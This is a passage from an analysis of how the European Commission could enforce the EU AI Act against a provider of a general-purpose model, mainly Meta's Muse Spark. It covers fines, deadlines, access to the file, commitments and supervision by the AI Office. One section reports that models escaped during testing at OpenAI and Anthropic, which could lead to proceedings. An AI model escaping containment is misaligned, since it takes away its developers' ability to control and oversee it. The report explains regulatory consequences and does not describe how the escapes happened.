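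The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. It can ask for more time, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

The response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that only supply evidence. Three weeks is little time to write a technical defence of a model, so a non-signatory should prepare its gap analysis and test records well before any case begins. Submitting an incorrect or incomplete response would break the procedural rules and might give the Commission a reason to reopen a closed case.

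### Who can read the file

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed.

The Commission normally discloses the full file only to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. They cannot be employees of the provider, and they may show the documents only to people who have signed the terms of disclosure. The Commission may withhold particular documents in exceptional cases, and it does not disclose its internal documents.

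This arrangement protects competitors that supply evidence but makes a technical defence harder. If the Commission compared Muse Spark's persuasiveness with confidential results from another developer, Meta's engineers might be unable to see those results. An outside expert would have to judge whether the comparison was fair without discussing the details with the engineers. Meta should therefore choose experts who already understand how such tests work.

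The Commission can also ask a provider to mark the business secrets in the information it submits, give reasons for each one and supply a version that others may read. If the provider does not do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### Time limits and appeals

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. Failing to assess a risk would probably count as continuing conduct for as long as the model remained on the market without an assessment.

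The five years start again whenever the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, opens proceedings or takes another investigative step, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. If it requested information in February 2032, it would have until February 2037, and no later request could extend the period beyond 1 March 2037. Time spent on a court case about the Commission's decision does not count. A provider should keep its records for at least ten years.

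*Article 101* of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. An appeal may be more useful to a company that has not signed the Code than to most others, since it could produce the first binding interpretation of "adequate" in Article 55. But the company would have to be fined first, and could wait years for a judgment.

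### The maximum fine for Meta

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- breached its duties under the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access for an evaluation.

Blocking an evaluation is itself an offence, so Meta could be fined for refusing to let the Commission test even a safe and compliant model.

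The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The fixed amount sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Freshfields explains that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole group, so Meta cannot lower the maximum by making a small subsidiary the provider.

Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025:

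3% × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion

That is about €5.3 billion at the average exchange rate for 2025. The Commission would use 2026 revenue for a decision taken in 2027. Article 101 does not specify whether the maximum applies to each infringement or to all of them together, which could matter to a company accused of both breaching Article 55 and blocking an evaluation.

All four offences carry the same maximum fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to answer requests or give access, but Article 101 has no such tier. Those figures come from Article 99, where they apply to false information about AI systems. A company that relied on them could underestimate the maximum fine for refusing access by two-thirds.

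The fine could be far below the maximum. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. Meta's Muse Spark entered the EU market in April 2026, almost four months before the Commission's power to fine began. If Meta had been in breach since April, it could argue that only the period after 2 August counts.

### What a non-signatory can offer in mitigation

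When it sets a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice. Meta has made none, and xAI has made commitments on safety and security but not on copyright. Adopting some of the Code's measures without signing could make an infringement less serious, but those measures would not count as commitments under the Code.

Article 101 gives binding commitments under Article 93 the same weight as commitments in a code of practice. Meta could therefore gain some of the benefit of signing by negotiating its own commitments on systemic risk, but only after the AI Office had begun a structured dialogue. These commitments would also be harder to withdraw from than the Code.

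The Act requires the Commission to consider both kinds of commitment when it sets a fine, but does not require it to lower the fine because of them. If a company promised to test for manipulation and then did not, the promise could make its failure look worse.

A careful gap analysis might also help Meta argue that it was not negligent. But in competition law, the Court of Justice has refused to let companies escape fines by relying on a lawyer's mistaken advice. If the Court took the same view here, good records of Meta's legal reasoning could show that it took its duties seriously, but wouldn't excuse a wrong interpretation of Article 55.

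### One supervisor for model and product

The Digital Omnibus also gives the AI Office more responsibility for products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus in its final form, the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

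The original Act gave the Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made the Office's competence exclusive and extended it to systems from other companies in the same group and to the platforms. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used by the police, in critical infrastructure and in certain regulated products.

Meta is covered in two ways. It built the Muse agent on its own model, and Facebook and Instagram are very large platforms. The same office will therefore supervise Muse Spark as a model and the agent as a product, though under different rules:

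| | Muse Spark as a model | The Muse agent as a product |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Articles 53 and 55 | Rules for AI systems, such as transparency and banned practices |
| Inspections of offices | No express power in Articles 92 and 93 | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same, but 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
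| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but no express power to impose them | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Officials inspecting a product can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may need a national judge's permission, and can call on the police if the company resists. Article 101 lists only the power to impose fines, though it mentions daily penalties when explaining how to set an amount. The maximum daily penalty would cost Meta about $27.5 million, based on its 2025 revenue.

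A single supervisor saves Meta from explaining the same technology to authorities in 27 countries, but also makes inconsistencies easier to find. The European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use information from a product investigation for the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the duties on models. An inspection of the Muse agent could therefore produce evidence about Muse Spark, as long as the Office did not use the inspection as a pretext to avoid the limits on its powers over models.

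For AI built into Facebook or Instagram, the Commission should start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, authorities may use information gathered under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They should also consider any fine the company has already received for the same conduct.

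Member states were wary of concentrating so much power in the Office. During the negotiations, Stieffatre reported that a compromise text would reduce the Office's discretion but give its investigations a firmer legal basis. The final law likewise sets out detailed inspection powers and explicitly bans using a general power to evade the limits on a specific one.

### No public case yet

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not announced them. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the escapes during testing could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would not have to treat the tests themselves as the infringement. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applies at that stage, which lawyers dispute.

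Both companies signed the Code, but the cases could also affect Meta because a decision on how early risk assessment must begin would interpret Article 55 for every provider.

### Staff and politics

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit that exercises these powers had 36 people, compared with the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030. The unit has to oversee companies with thousands of engineers, and the Omnibus has given the AI Office many consumer products to supervise as well. A recital of the Omnibus calls for enough permanent technical staff but leaves the number to the EU's budget procedure.

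The Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs for enforcement. It can hire outside evaluators, and Mätzler notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. But outside experts cannot decide which models to test, assess the results' legal significance or defend a decision in court, so the Commission needs experienced staff of its own.

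The Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team behind those cases was larger and had experience from competition law. A fine on an AI developer before late 2027 would therefore be fast, except perhaps for a simple offence such as refusing to answer.

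Stan (2026) describes a political obstacle too in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The United States threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google, and most leading model developers are American. Stan also mentions that the EU waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Commission could not order access at the time, so the delay is poor evidence of how it will use its new powers. The tariff threat is more relevant because a large fine on Meta could provoke the same reaction.

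The Commission's preparations against OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this pressure has not stopped it from investigating American companies. But opening an investigation is politically easier than imposing a multibillion-euro fine or removing a popular product. Binding commitments are a likely compromise, since the Commission could present them as a success and the company would avoid a fine.

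The Commission's limited staff and political caution protect a provider least when a breach is easy to prove. The Commission doesn't need a model evaluation to establish that a training summary is missing or that a company has ignored a formal request. A modest fine for either would also be easier to defend in Washington than a penalty based on a disputed reading of "adequate".
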